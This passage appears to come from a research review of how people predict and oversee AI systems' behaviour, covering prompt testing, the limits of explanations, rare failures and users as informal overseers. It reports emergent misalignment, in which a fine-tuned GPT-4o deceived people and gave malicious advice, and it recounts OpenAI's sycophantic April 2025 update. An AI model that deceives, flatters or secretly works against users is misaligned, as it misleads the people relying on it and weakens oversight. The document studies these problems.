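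People who saw the chart rated its helpfulness 6 out of 7 on average. They also trusted their chatbot slightly more at the end than the other group did (5.6 out of 7, compared with 5.1), but their trust had not risen significantly more during the session. The chart was a useful warning for at least one participant, who had asked for truth and honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot wasn't prioritizing either, and then got false information from it.

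### Judging a prompt from one good answer

Deployers can test a prompt by talking to the chatbot, but they may stop too soon. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that people without expertise in AI who tried to design prompts tended to judge a prompt from a single success.

A single successful test is weak evidence of how often a prompt will fail. If a chatbot ignores an instruction in one conversation out of five, one test will go well 80% of the time, and ten tests will all go well about 11% of the time (0.8^10). A deployer would need 14 tests to be 95% sure of seeing at least one failure.

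Those tests also have to include situations where the problem can appear. Sycophancy shows when a user says something mistaken or proposes something unwise, so a deployer who asks only sensible questions could test for a week without seeing it. Karny and colleagues' participants had ten minutes to chat and sent eight or nine messages on average. They were very satisfied with their chatbots, though they had seen little of the chatbots' behavior.

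### Whether experts foresee the effects of training

Some deployers also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Even researchers can find the results hard to predict. In *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, a 2026 interview by 80,000 Hours, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans says his team fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws that users hadn't asked for. The model then began to give malicious advice, deceive people and sometimes praise Nazis in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, broad misconduct that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behavior.

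The effect depended on details that a deployer could easily overlook. The misconduct disappeared when Evans's team trained the model on secure code instead, and mostly disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for instance to use in a computer security class.

Evans says the team ran "a little survey" to see whether people could predict the finding without knowing it had already happened. The respondents did not expect it. Evans knows of no earlier theory that predicted it, and says it surprised most researchers.

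This is some evidence that experts can still be surprised by an AI's behavior, but it is a weak test of how well they predict in general. The survey was small, and researchers are most likely to run one when the result surprised them too. A fair test would include many training experiments, some with dramatic results and some in which nothing happened.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind for AI forecasters, with more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a problem such as deception or sycophancy significantly worse. The answer was "yes" for only about 22% of the questions in the main test set, so a forecaster who always said "no" would have been right about 78% of the time. The researchers therefore also scored forecasters on a version in which half the answers were "yes".

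Leading models did no better than guessing on that version when the researchers simply asked them for a forecast. Accuracy was 48.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51.0% for Claude Fable 5. Models did worse than chance when they forecast how fine-tuning would change their own behavior.

A more structured method was right 69.7% of the time, with a skill score of 0.39. An AI reads the training data and rates how strongly and how broadly the data encourages misbehavior. A simple statistical formula then combines those ratings with how often the problem being forecast has appeared in other training runs and how prone the model already was to it. Asking how common a problem usually is before judging the particular case seems to help any forecaster.

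Chen and colleagues measured misbehavior with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may not match how it acts in open conversation. They also compared their method only with other automated forecasts, so it is unclear how human experts would do on the same questions.

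## Whether explanations improve predictions

Developers often add explanations to an AI system to help users understand it. An explanation can be a list of the words that influenced a classifier, a visible formula, or a chatbot's own account of why it gave an answer. If explanations give people a more accurate mental model of the system, they should also help people predict what it will do. Early results were mixed. Showing people similar pictures only slightly improved their predictions of the baseball classifier, and showing people a game agent's estimates improved predictions of some moves but worsened predictions of others.

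### How researchers test explanations

The standard test compares how accurately people predict a system's output with and without explanations. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, 2020) used two versions. In forward simulation, people study some examples and then predict the system's output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the system's output, then predict the output for a changed version of that input. (Mohit Bansal is not the Gagan Bansal who led the experiments with Marvin.)

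A fair test of whether explanations improve predictions must use explanations that don't reveal the answers. LIME, a popular explanation method, lists the features that mattered most for an output and can show the probability the classifier assigns to each category. Someone who sees that the classifier gave a movie review a 92% probability of being positive can predict its answer for that review without understanding how it works. In three earlier studies, people made predictions about the same items that had been explained to them, but Hase and Bansal tested people only on new or altered inputs.

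They also chose the items so that a simple rule would score 50%. In the forward test, the classifier was wrong on half the items, and in the counterfactual test, half of the changes altered its answer. People predicted the classifier's answer to every item once without explanations and once with them. The difference in accuracy shows how much the explanations helped, although in the forward test people also saw the examples again, which might have helped by itself.

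### Five methods and few clear gains

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from 32 students who had taken a computer science or statistics course and were asked to predict the outputs of two classifiers. One classifier labeled sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other used people's records to classify whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Without explanations, the students predicted the first classifier's outputs with about 63% accuracy and the second's with about 71%.

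Besides LIME, the researchers tested Anchor, a prototype method, and a decision-boundary method. Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the output, the prototype method shows the most similar example the model has learned, and the decision-boundary method shows small edits that would flip the output. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, first by type of data and then by type of test.

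| Method | Reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME's for income and the prototype method's in the counterfactual test. Even if no method worked, about one of the 20 would look significant by chance, so neither result is secure. The margins of error were around 8 to 13 points, so the study could also have missed useful gains.

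A true explanation may not help people predict a new case if it doesn't apply to that case. The classifier rated a sentence about "a bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" made this rating very likely. In the altered sentence, the film was "teary" and a few other words had changed, so the rule no longer applied and couldn't be used to predict that the rating would become negative. After seeing explanations from the various methods, students got only 7 of 13 predictions right for this sentence.

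### Predicting a price without seeing that it is wrong

Even an explanation that improves predictions may not help people catch mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online workers, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some workers saw the model's formula, and others saw only its output. The formula used either two features of the apartment or eight, but the researchers made both versions predict the same price for almost every apartment. The simpler one was:

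predicted price = fixed amount + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet

In the first experiment, workers practiced on ten New York apartments. For each of 12 more, they guessed what price the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Workers who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately, but those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than workers who saw no formula.

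The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, as it would in a large family apartment, so the model's price was much too high. Workers who had seen a formula corrected this price less than workers who hadn't. The result was the same in a second experiment, in which the researchers lowered prices to levels more typical of the United States. Results for a less unusual apartment, with two bathrooms, were less clear.

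Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why people who understood the model better corrected it less. The first is anchoring, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their own estimate toward it. Workers without a formula seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed that it would predict a lower price than it did. Workers who knew the two-feature formula correctly guessed that it would predict an inflated price. Each worker's guess was still on the screen when they estimated the apartment's real price. The second reason is that the numbers in the formula may have distracted people from the apartment itself.

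In a third experiment, workers priced all the apartments before they heard about the model, and seeing its formula made no difference to how well they corrected it. In the fourth, workers didn't have to guess the model's price, so that guess couldn't anchor them. Those who saw the formula still corrected the model less, but the difference was not significant when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

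This fits the idea that the formula distracted people, but the message would have helped anyone who overlooked the layout, whatever the reason. Some workers may also have accepted the high price because they could see how the formula produced it. Whichever explanation is right, accurate predictions can make a mistake harder to notice. A high price gives someone who expected a low one a reason to look again, but it doesn't surprise someone who has already applied the formula. To notice the mistake, that person also needs to consider what the apartment is really worth.

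The formula still helped the researchers find the flaw in advance. They designed the three-bathroom apartment after noticing how much the formula adds for each bathroom. So an explanation can help people find a flaw, as the game agent's reward bars did, and still make them worse at checking individual outputs.

### When a chatbot explains its own answer

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could use a language model's plain-language explanations of its answers to predict how it would answer related questions. For example, GPT-4 said that a BLT, a bacon sandwich, is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco rarely eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said that it isn't.

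The researchers had language models write related yes-or-no questions, and people judged which answer, if any, followed from the explanation. They then calculated:

precision = questions where the model gave the expected answer / questions where the explanation implied an answer

Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Whether the model wrote its explanation before or after answering made no clear difference.

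These figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody predicted the answers without them. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If the related questions were equally hard, someone who knew the right answers could have predicted about 76% of the models' answers without reading any explanation. The average precision of 80% would then give a skill score of only 0.16. But the explanations clearly affected what people expected, because precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made a model justify the answer it hadn't chosen.

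In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers in 700, which could easily be due to chance.

Explanations improved accuracy most, from 76% to 82%, when the new question included extra facts. When the new question reversed an assumption behind the original one, accuracy was only 36% without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. One volunteer noted that GPT-4's explanation relied on all conditions being met, but couldn't tell what GPT-4 would answer once a condition had changed.

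AI models' explanations may contain more information than people manage to use. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that when language models predicted other models' answers, seeing those models' explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The explanations that helped most corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But the study had no human predictors, and language models may pick up on clues that people would miss.

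### Which steps of the reasoning matter

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. A reader might use this reasoning to work out what the answer depends on, and so what would change it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps influence later ones. They took reasoning that two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for simple math problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

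The researchers showed 80 people with university degrees 50 such later sentences and asked which of four earlier sentences had influenced each one. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, which gives a skill score of 0.05. Even when at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

In one problem, a man runs several 60-meter sprints, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The option that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began to plan what to work out first instead of stating the distance. Deleting another option, which mentioned the 60 meters, made no difference, perhaps because the problem also gave the distance.

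Levy and colleagues found that people can't reliably trace how one sentence of a model's reasoning leads to another. They didn't ask people to predict the model's answers, so their result doesn't show that the reasoning is useless for that. For example, deleting "let me break this down" changed what the model wrote next, but the model might still have reached the same total.

### Learning what an agent is trying to do

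Explanations seem to help much more when they identify a system's goal. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 29 people watched agents in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. A medic could rescue victims, and an engineer could clear rubble. Some agents dealt with victims or rubble as soon as they found them, while others explored every room first. An engineer walking east might be heading for rubble or for an unexplored room, and its next move could depend on which goal it had.

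To explain the agent's moves, the researchers trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no checks, to imitate the agent. A language model then turned the checks that led to a particular move, such as whether a room contained rubble, into a short explanation. Participants predicted the agent's next move, read an explanation of its latest move, and predicted again.

The explanations greatly improved predictions, but the paper gives two different figures for how much. According to its appendix, they multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by 14 compared with no explanation. The main text puts that improvement at 4 and gives 14 for a different comparison. Someone who was right 40% of the time without an explanation would be right about 90% of the time with one by the appendix's figure, or about 73% by the main text's. Explanations written by a human expert did not significantly improve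 predictions.

This was an easier test than Hase and Bansal's. A participant who reads that the engineer went east because there is rubble two rooms to the east can easily predict its next move. Zhang and colleagues also told participants to base their predictions on the explanation. The result shows that people can use accurate information about an agent's immediate goal. To find out whether participants had learned how the agent generally behaves, the researchers would have had to test them on a new map without explanations.

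### Being told where a system fails

Users can also learn when a system makes errors without learning why. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, call this kind of information a behavior description. For example, users might be told that a system confuses two kinds of bird 80% of the time.

In one study, 225 online workers each did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that they believed was 90% accurate. The AI's answers were a fixed set that the researchers had prepared. A third group had the same AI and also saw a description of its behavior whenever an item belonged to one of two types on which the AI was right only 40% or 20% of the time.

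Workers who had the AI and the descriptions were about 14 percentage points more accurate on reviews than those who worked alone, and about 8 points more accurate on birds. They did no better on satellite images, where people working alone were already about 90% accurate. But they were not significantly more accurate overall on any task than workers who had the AI without descriptions. The study had only about 25 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

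The clearest benefit was for two similar kinds of woodpecker, where workers who saw the descriptions did significantly better than those who had only the AI. Once they knew the AI confused these two birds, they could look at the picture and choose the other one.

The descriptions didn't noticeably help with fake reviews. The AI was right about only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks, so workers could have gotten 80% of them right by always choosing the opposite of its answer, without knowing how to recognize a fake review. A description such as "for reviews like this, the opposite answer is usually right" might have worked better than a bare accuracy figure. Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions be simple, cover only common or serious failures, and make clear what the user should do.

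### Helpful explanations and convincing ones

People are poor judges of which explanations help them. Hase and Bansal asked students to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, and found no sign that higher ratings went with better predictions. In the search-and-rescue study, participants liked another kind of explanation about as much as those based on the decision tree, although it led to much worse predictions. Some preferred it even after recognizing that it didn't match the agent's strategy.

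Language models' explanations can also seem plausible without helping people predict what the model will do. Chen and colleagues had people rate how plausible each explanation was. The ratings had a correlation of only about 0.01 with precision, which measures how often predictions based on an explanation match the model's actual answers. The raters agreed with one another much more closely (0.39), so careless ratings can't fully explain the result. If developers train models to give explanations that people approve of, the explanations may become more convincing without becoming more useful. Explanations can also make people overconfident. Hong and Roth's volunteers' confidence in their predictions rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy barely changed.

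An explanation helps most when it contains a rule that the system really follows and that applies to the next case. Suppose a bank's software turns down a loan application and explains, "We turn down anyone who missed two payments in the past year." If that is true, people can predict that the next applicant who missed two payments will also be turned down. "We considered your whole financial situation" wouldn't help them predict anything, because it would fit any decision.

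Hong and Roth saw from volunteers' reasons for their predictions that GPT-4's explanations could help or mislead. One explanation mentioned a program that gives eligible students free or cheaper school lunches, which a volunteer could apply to a new question about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth present this as a case where a plausible detail misled someone.

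A specific rule can do more harm than a vague one if the system doesn't follow it, as the sandwich example shows. People may not be able to tell whether an explanation is true by reading it, since participants in the search-and-rescue study could not reliably spot false statements in explanations. But a user can test a chatbot's explanation by changing one detail of the question, predicting the new answer, and then asking. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's answers and explanations can vary even when the question stays the same, so it helps to repeat the test.

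## Why accuracy levels off and misconceptions last

Few of the experiments described so far measured people's accuracy both before and after they used a system. The table gives the available figures. Each year is the year of testing or, if that is unknown, the year of publication.

| System | Interaction | Feedback | Baseline | First accuracy | Last accuracy | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
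| Five feeds built on a familiar idea (2026) | 20 minutes, 10 practice questions | Yes | 50% | Not measured | 85% | 0.70 at the end |
| Twenty other feeds (2026) | The same | Yes | 50% | Not measured | 54% | 0.08 at the end |
| AuPair radio (2012) | 5 days | No | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | – |
| Baseball classifier, picture only (2022) | 60 pictures | Yes | 70% | 60% | 64% | −0.33 to −0.20 |
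| Baseball classifier, with similar pictures (2022) | 60 pictures | Yes | 70% | 62% | 72% | −0.28 to 0.05 |
| Vicki, right or wrong (2017) | 50 photographs | Yes | 58% | 63%* | 76% | 0.10 to 0.42 |
| Vicki, exact answer (2017) | 50 photographs | Yes | 31% | 21%* | 51% | −0.15 to 0.29 |
| Agent with four targets (2019) | 14 decisions | Yes | 25% | No overall figure | No overall figure | – |
| Agent with 36 squares (2024) | 17 decisions | Yes | Not measured | Only size of error | Only size of error | – |
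| Cruise control, limits (2022) | 24 weeks | Only on the road | About 40% | 57.5%† | 65.9%† | 0.29 to 0.43 |
| Trivia AI (2023) | 16 sets of 12 questions | Yes | Not measured | Only estimated totals | Only estimated totals | – |
| GPT-4o's choices (2025) | None | No | Not measured | Only distance from its choices | Not measured | – |

\* From other people, who got no feedback.
† Correct answers to questions about the system, not predictions.

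People improved with Vicki, cruise control and the trivia AI, mostly early on. They showed no sign of improvement with AuPair or the two game agents.

The point where learning stops is harder to identify, because some apparent plateaus may only reflect sessions that ended too soon. Only the car owners and the trivia workers kept going long enough for researchers to see progress slow while use continued. Practice with Vicki stopped after 50 photographs, so the effect of further practice is unknown.

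These results can't be combined into a single learning rate because the studies count experience in different units (photographs, weeks or sets of questions) and have different baselines. The number of possible answers also affects accuracy. Koujalgi and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car approaching a construction zone marked with cones. Someone with a fair idea of how the car drives may do well if asked whether it will hit a cone, but badly if asked which one.

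How fast people learn also depends on how often the system does the thing they need to learn about.

### Failures too rare to meet

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of its uses, and each use is independent of the others. Then

chance of seeing no failure in *n* uses = (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Failure rate | No failure in 10 uses | In 50 uses | In 300 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 0.5% | Almost 0% |
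| 1 in 100 | 90% | 61% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 95% | 74% |

If an assistant fails once in 1,000 uses, a user has a 95% chance of getting through the first 50 without seeing a failure. They would need about 3,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

The same formula gives the highest plausible failure rate after *n* uses without a failure. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, so after 30 such uses the true rate could still be close to 10%.

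Accuracy levels off partly because failures can be rare. If an assistant succeeds 99.9% of the time, a user who has never seen it fail will expect it to succeed every time. Those predictions will be right 99.9% of the time but have a skill score of zero, and further use barely changes either number.

Users also have to recognize a failure when it happens. If someone notices only one failure in five, *p* in the formula falls to a fifth of its value. With a failure rate of 1 in 100, the chance of noticing no failures in 300 uses then rises from 5% to 55%.

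Real failures also tend to cluster in particular situations. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses overall might fail one time in ten in a situation that makes up 1% of everyone's use. Someone who never gets into that situation can use the system for years without seeing a failure, but that experience won't help them predict how it will behave there. Drivers who forgot the limits they had read about but never encountered were unprepared in the same way.

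### First impressions

Even when people see a system's weaknesses, the timing can matter. In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022) gave 110 university students a tool that searched cooking videos for actions such as washing a carrot. The students spent about 20 minutes using it to check whether kitchen staff followed a list of rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things the tool recognized well, and four involved things it often got wrong. About half the students started with the rules involving things the tool recognized well, and the rest started with the other four.

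All the students worked through the same rules, but in different orders. Those who began with the tool's strengths got more of the rules wrong, which Nourani and colleagues attributed to relying on it too much. Those who began with its weaknesses made fewer mistakes, but they underestimated how well the tool recognized the things it was good at.

These effects were modest, with the order explaining about 6% of the variation between students on each measure. The order did not significantly affect how accurately students judged the tool's weaknesses or predicted whether it would match a particular image to a search. Those predictions were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that first impressions affect reliance than that they affect predictive accuracy.

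Both groups ran about the same number of searches per rule, so there is little evidence that a good first impression lasts because people stop checking and miss later errors, although one group may have looked at the results less carefully. Some errors were also hard for anyone to find. The tool sorted videos into matches and non-matches, so any match it missed was among the non-matches, usually the larger set. Nourani and colleagues suspect that students overlooked many of these missed matches, which could explain why the two groups had similar opinions of the tool's weaknesses.

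They also cite an earlier experiment in which early errors made people rely less on a system, while later errors reduced their reliance only temporarily. If that is typical, when a system works well for its first month, errors in its second month will have a less lasting effect on how much people rely on it.

### Being told what a chatbot is like

People can form an impression of a system before they use it. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) had 310 people talk to a mental-health chatbot for about half an hour. The researchers told some participants that the chatbot cared about them, others that it had no motives, and the rest that it was manipulative. Regardless of the description, about half talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, and the others talked to a version of ELIZA, a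 simple rule-based program from the 1960s. Participants then rated the chatbot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

| What participants heard | Trust in the GPT-3 chatbot | Trust in ELIZA |
|---|---|---|
| It is manipulative | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| It has no motives | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| It is caring | 5.1 | 1.8 |

People apparently found a flattering description of a chatbot easier to accept. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* (2023), 88% of those told the chatbot was caring believed it, compared with 44% of those told it was manipulative.

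The descriptions did not significantly affect participants' trust in ELIZA, which they found repetitive and often nonsensical. This suggests that what people hear about a system matters most when its behavior is good enough to be consistent with several descriptions. A fluent chatbot that offers sympathy could be caring, manipulative or neither, and half an hour of conversation won't show which.

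A user's belief about a chatbot may also be self-confirming, because the chatbot responds to what the user writes. In conversations with the GPT-3 chatbot, both sides became more negative over time if the user thought it was manipulative, while the tone hardly changed if the user thought it was caring. But this comparison groups people by what they believed afterwards, not by what they had heard beforehand, so some may have decided the chatbot was manipulative because the conversation was going badly.

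Participants rated the chatbot but didn't predict its replies, so the study can't show whether a false description makes predictions worse. The study also ended after one session. The drivers who learned about Super Cruise under one of two names are better evidence that the effect of an introduction can last through some experience, though they had only half an hour of it.

### Beliefs taken from other users

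People also hear about AI systems from friends and strangers online, who are often wrong. The one experiment that directly tested whether this spreads misconceptions found no significant harm.

In *Evaluating What Others Say* (2024), Do, Brachman and colleagues studied a system that turns a sentence such as "when there's a new incident, send an email" into a small automated program. After trying it out, 26 online workers each read three comments from earlier users, some of which were false. One false comment claimed that sentences in the passive voice worked best, but the system treated active and passive sentences alike. Another 13 workers read no comments. Among those who read comments, the number of true ones had no significant effect on how well they understood the system afterwards.

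With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The workers had also used the system before reading anything, and each comment came from a single stranger. Do and colleagues think a claim from an expert, or one that many people repeat, might be more persuasive.

They also conclude that participants were good at telling true comments from false ones, though their figures show only modest skill. Participants accepted 39 of the 44 true comments but also 18 of the 34 false ones. They were right 71% of the time, compared with 56% if they had accepted every comment, which gives a skill score of about 0.3. Of the 26 participants, 18 misjudged at least one comment.

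Fifteen of the 26 could test each comment by giving the system three sentences of their own. This improved their general understanding of the system compared with people who only read the comments, but it did not make them better at judging which comments were true. Only four of the 15 changed their minds about any comment, and the group's confidence in its judgments rose from 5.3 to 6.0 out of 7.

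This can happen when people test only the cases where they expect a claim to hold. Someone checking the claim about the passive voice might write three passive sentences, see the claim hold each time, and feel sure of it, though they would learn more from trying a single active sentence.

Finally, participants wrote or edited comments for future users, and a third of these comments (39 of 117) were false. People do pass on wrong ideas, then, though this experiment couldn't show that those ideas become established.

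### Feeling that one understands

People who think they already understand a system have little reason to keep learning about it. Psychologists call one version of this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts a 2002 study in which Rozenblit and Keil found that people's confidence that they knew how things like zippers and bicycles work fell sharply when they had to explain them in detail.

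Explanations from an AI can create the same feeling. *Irresponsible Counselors* also describes a study by Chromik and colleagues, whose participants felt they understood a model after reading explanations of its behavior but then predicted its decisions poorly. In Nourani and colleagues' study with the cooking videos, some students could see which parts of a video the tool had used and what it had detected there. They predicted its output about as accurately as students without explanations (59.9% versus 60.1%) but were significantly more confident in their predictions.

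In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested explanations under conditions more likely to expose a weakness. They used systems that answer questions about pictures and secretly removed the color from some pictures before the systems processed them. The 160 participants always saw the pictures in color. In one case, a system gave the season as fall "because the trees are green and the grass is dry", although it had received a gray picture, which could not show that anything was green.

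Half the participants saw only the answers, and half also saw explanations. Sieker and colleagues expected the explanations to help people notice that something was wrong with the systems' color vision. Instead, people who saw explanations generally rated the systems as more competent, whether or not the answers were good.

More information doesn't always make people more confident. In the baseball experiment, workers who saw four similar pictures predicted the classifier better than the other workers did, but Glasgow and colleagues report that they were slightly less confident (4.75 out of 7, compared with 4.89). The similar pictures often belonged to a different category from the picture in question, which may have made it obvious that the classifier was hard to predict. People don't see that difficulty when they are given a neat explanation. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to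 Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) cites earlier work that found people are especially likely to misread an explanation when they can't easily tell what it leaves out.

Long use may have a similar effect. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) argues that people who have used an assistant for weeks may skip its explanations because they think they already know how it works. This is an argument, not a finding, but it fits the results for the AuPair listeners and the car owners, whose confidence rose more than their knowledge did.

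### Wrong theories that keep working

A misconception can also last because it usually gives the right prediction. In the feed experiment, Popowski and colleagues found that 8% of participants scored at least 80% with a theory that bore little or no relation to the real algorithm. Someone like that gets about eight of ten practice questions right, which is much the same record they would see if their theory were correct and the algorithm made occasional random errors. The two wrong answers therefore give them little reason to abandon it.

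Some theories can't be disproved, such as the belief that a feed shows whatever the platform wants people to see. Popowski and colleagues also suggest that users who can't explain everything with one theory keep several and pick whichever fits.

Mueller and colleagues describe research on how students hold on to oversimplified ideas. Wrong beliefs often support one another, and learners protect them from contrary evidence with arguments called knowledge shields. For example, a chatbot user might believe that the chatbot looks everything up and that its sources are reliable. When it gets a date wrong, the user can blame the website and keep both beliefs.

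### When a rough idea is enough

Arguably, these errors don't matter much. People use refrigerators without understanding thermodynamics, and a listener who is wrong about why a recommender picked a song can still skip it. Popowski and colleagues similarly suggest that someone who browses a feed for entertainment may need only the idea that popular posts rise and inappropriate ones sink.

The reply is right when errors are cheap, easy to notice and easy to undo. A rough figure for "cheap" comes from comparing the 3/*n* limit with *c*/*L*, the cost of a check divided by the cost of an error. Experience alone justifies skipping the check only if 3/*n* is the smaller of the two, which means that

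*L* < *c* × *n*/3

If a check takes one minute, a user can reasonably stop checking after 30 uses without an error, provided they would lose less than about ten minutes to an error. This covers song recommendations and most first drafts of emails. If they would lose a full working day (480 minutes), they would need 1,440 error-free uses. This rule is cautious, and someone with other good evidence of reliability, such as published test results, can stop sooner. It assumes that the user would have noticed any failures and that the next use is like the earlier ones.

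That last assumption often doesn't hold. A rough model may be adequate for years and then fail after an update, or when the user tries something new. It is also little help in unusual cases. Popowski and colleagues give the example of a person who posts about past self-harm to find others in recovery. The rule "inappropriate posts sink" is too rough for this person, who needs to know exactly which posts the platform treats as inappropriate.

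Popowski and colleagues also think people often need to know how an algorithm works internally to notice its errors, but the experiments on cover letters and apartment prices give reason to doubt that this knowledge is enough.

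## Users and deployers as informal overseers

A user who notices an error usually can't fix it. Companies that release AI systems rely partly on informal overseers, meaning users and deployers who notice and report misbehavior although nobody has trained or appointed them as monitors. (A deployer is a person or organization that puts an AI system to use, often after configuring it, without having built the model.)

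### From misbehavior to correction

For an informal overseer to get a fault corrected, five things have to happen.

| Step | What it requires | Does it depend on prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| The behavior is visible | Someone sees the output or a record of it | No |
| Someone finds it unexpected | An expectation that the behavior contradicts | Yes, unless the harm is obvious |
| They judge it a fault | A standard for what the system should do | Partly, because they have to blame the right cause |
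| They report it | A place to report it and a reason to bother | No |
| Someone acts | Authority over the system and a fix that works | Yes, to foresee what the fix will do |

People can notice an obvious harm without a mental model of the AI. If a coding agent deletes a user's photographs, the user will notice regardless of what they expected it to do. Prediction matters more when each output looks acceptable by itself, as when a chatbot becomes slightly more flattering. It also matters when someone has to step in before the harm happens. The drivers who hit the garbage bag on Volvo's test track realized too late that the car would not steer around it.

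A mental model also helps people blame the right cause. Some Facebook users, for example, wrongly blamed their friends when the algorithm left posts out of their feeds.

Other faults stay hidden from the people they affect. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes an experiment in which AI agents made deals for people. Participants with the weaker agent, Claude Haiku, got clearly worse prices than those with Claude Opus, but rated the fairness of their deals almost the same (4.06 for Haiku, 4.05 for Opus). Of 28 people who used both agents in different rounds, 17 preferred the Opus round and 11 the Haiku round. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Participants couldn't see the deals a better agent would have made, so an agent that secretly favored the other side would be just as hard to notice.

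Having many users can make up for weak steps. Suppose a fault affects a million people, and 20% of them get a clear example of it. If 10% of those find it unexpected, half of those think it is a fault, and 1% of those report it, the company will receive

1,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.01 = 100 reports

With 2,000 users, the expected number of reports is 0.2, so probably nobody would report the behavior. If users were twice as likely to notice unexpected behavior, both figures would double. But if users can't see the behavior, none of them will report it, however many there are.

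### GPT-4o's April 2025 update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. As well as flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, a few days later, the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

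Before the release, the update did well on most of OpenAI's checks. Automated tests of the model's behavior generally looked good, and so did ratings and usage data from an A/B test that gave the new version to a small number of users. None of the checks required for a release measured sycophancy, though staff had discussed the risk for a while.

Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model said it "felt" slightly off. They had not identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI chose to trust the positive numbers over these impressions and later called this the wrong decision. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, points out that odd models are common during development and that it can be very hard to tell what is off about one.

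Users' ratings may also have helped cause the problem. OpenAI had trained the update with an added reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. It believes that this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A user who clicks thumbs-up after a compliment reports only that they liked one answer, and they may not know that the chatbot now compliments everyone.

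OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, about three and a half days after the release began, the company changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the update was withdrawn about five days after its release began.

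This is good evidence that users can help catch a fault that a company's own tests miss. OpenAI concluded that real-world use helps it find subtle problems. But it lists user feedback as one of several signals, so it is unclear whether complaints alone would have been enough to catch the fault.

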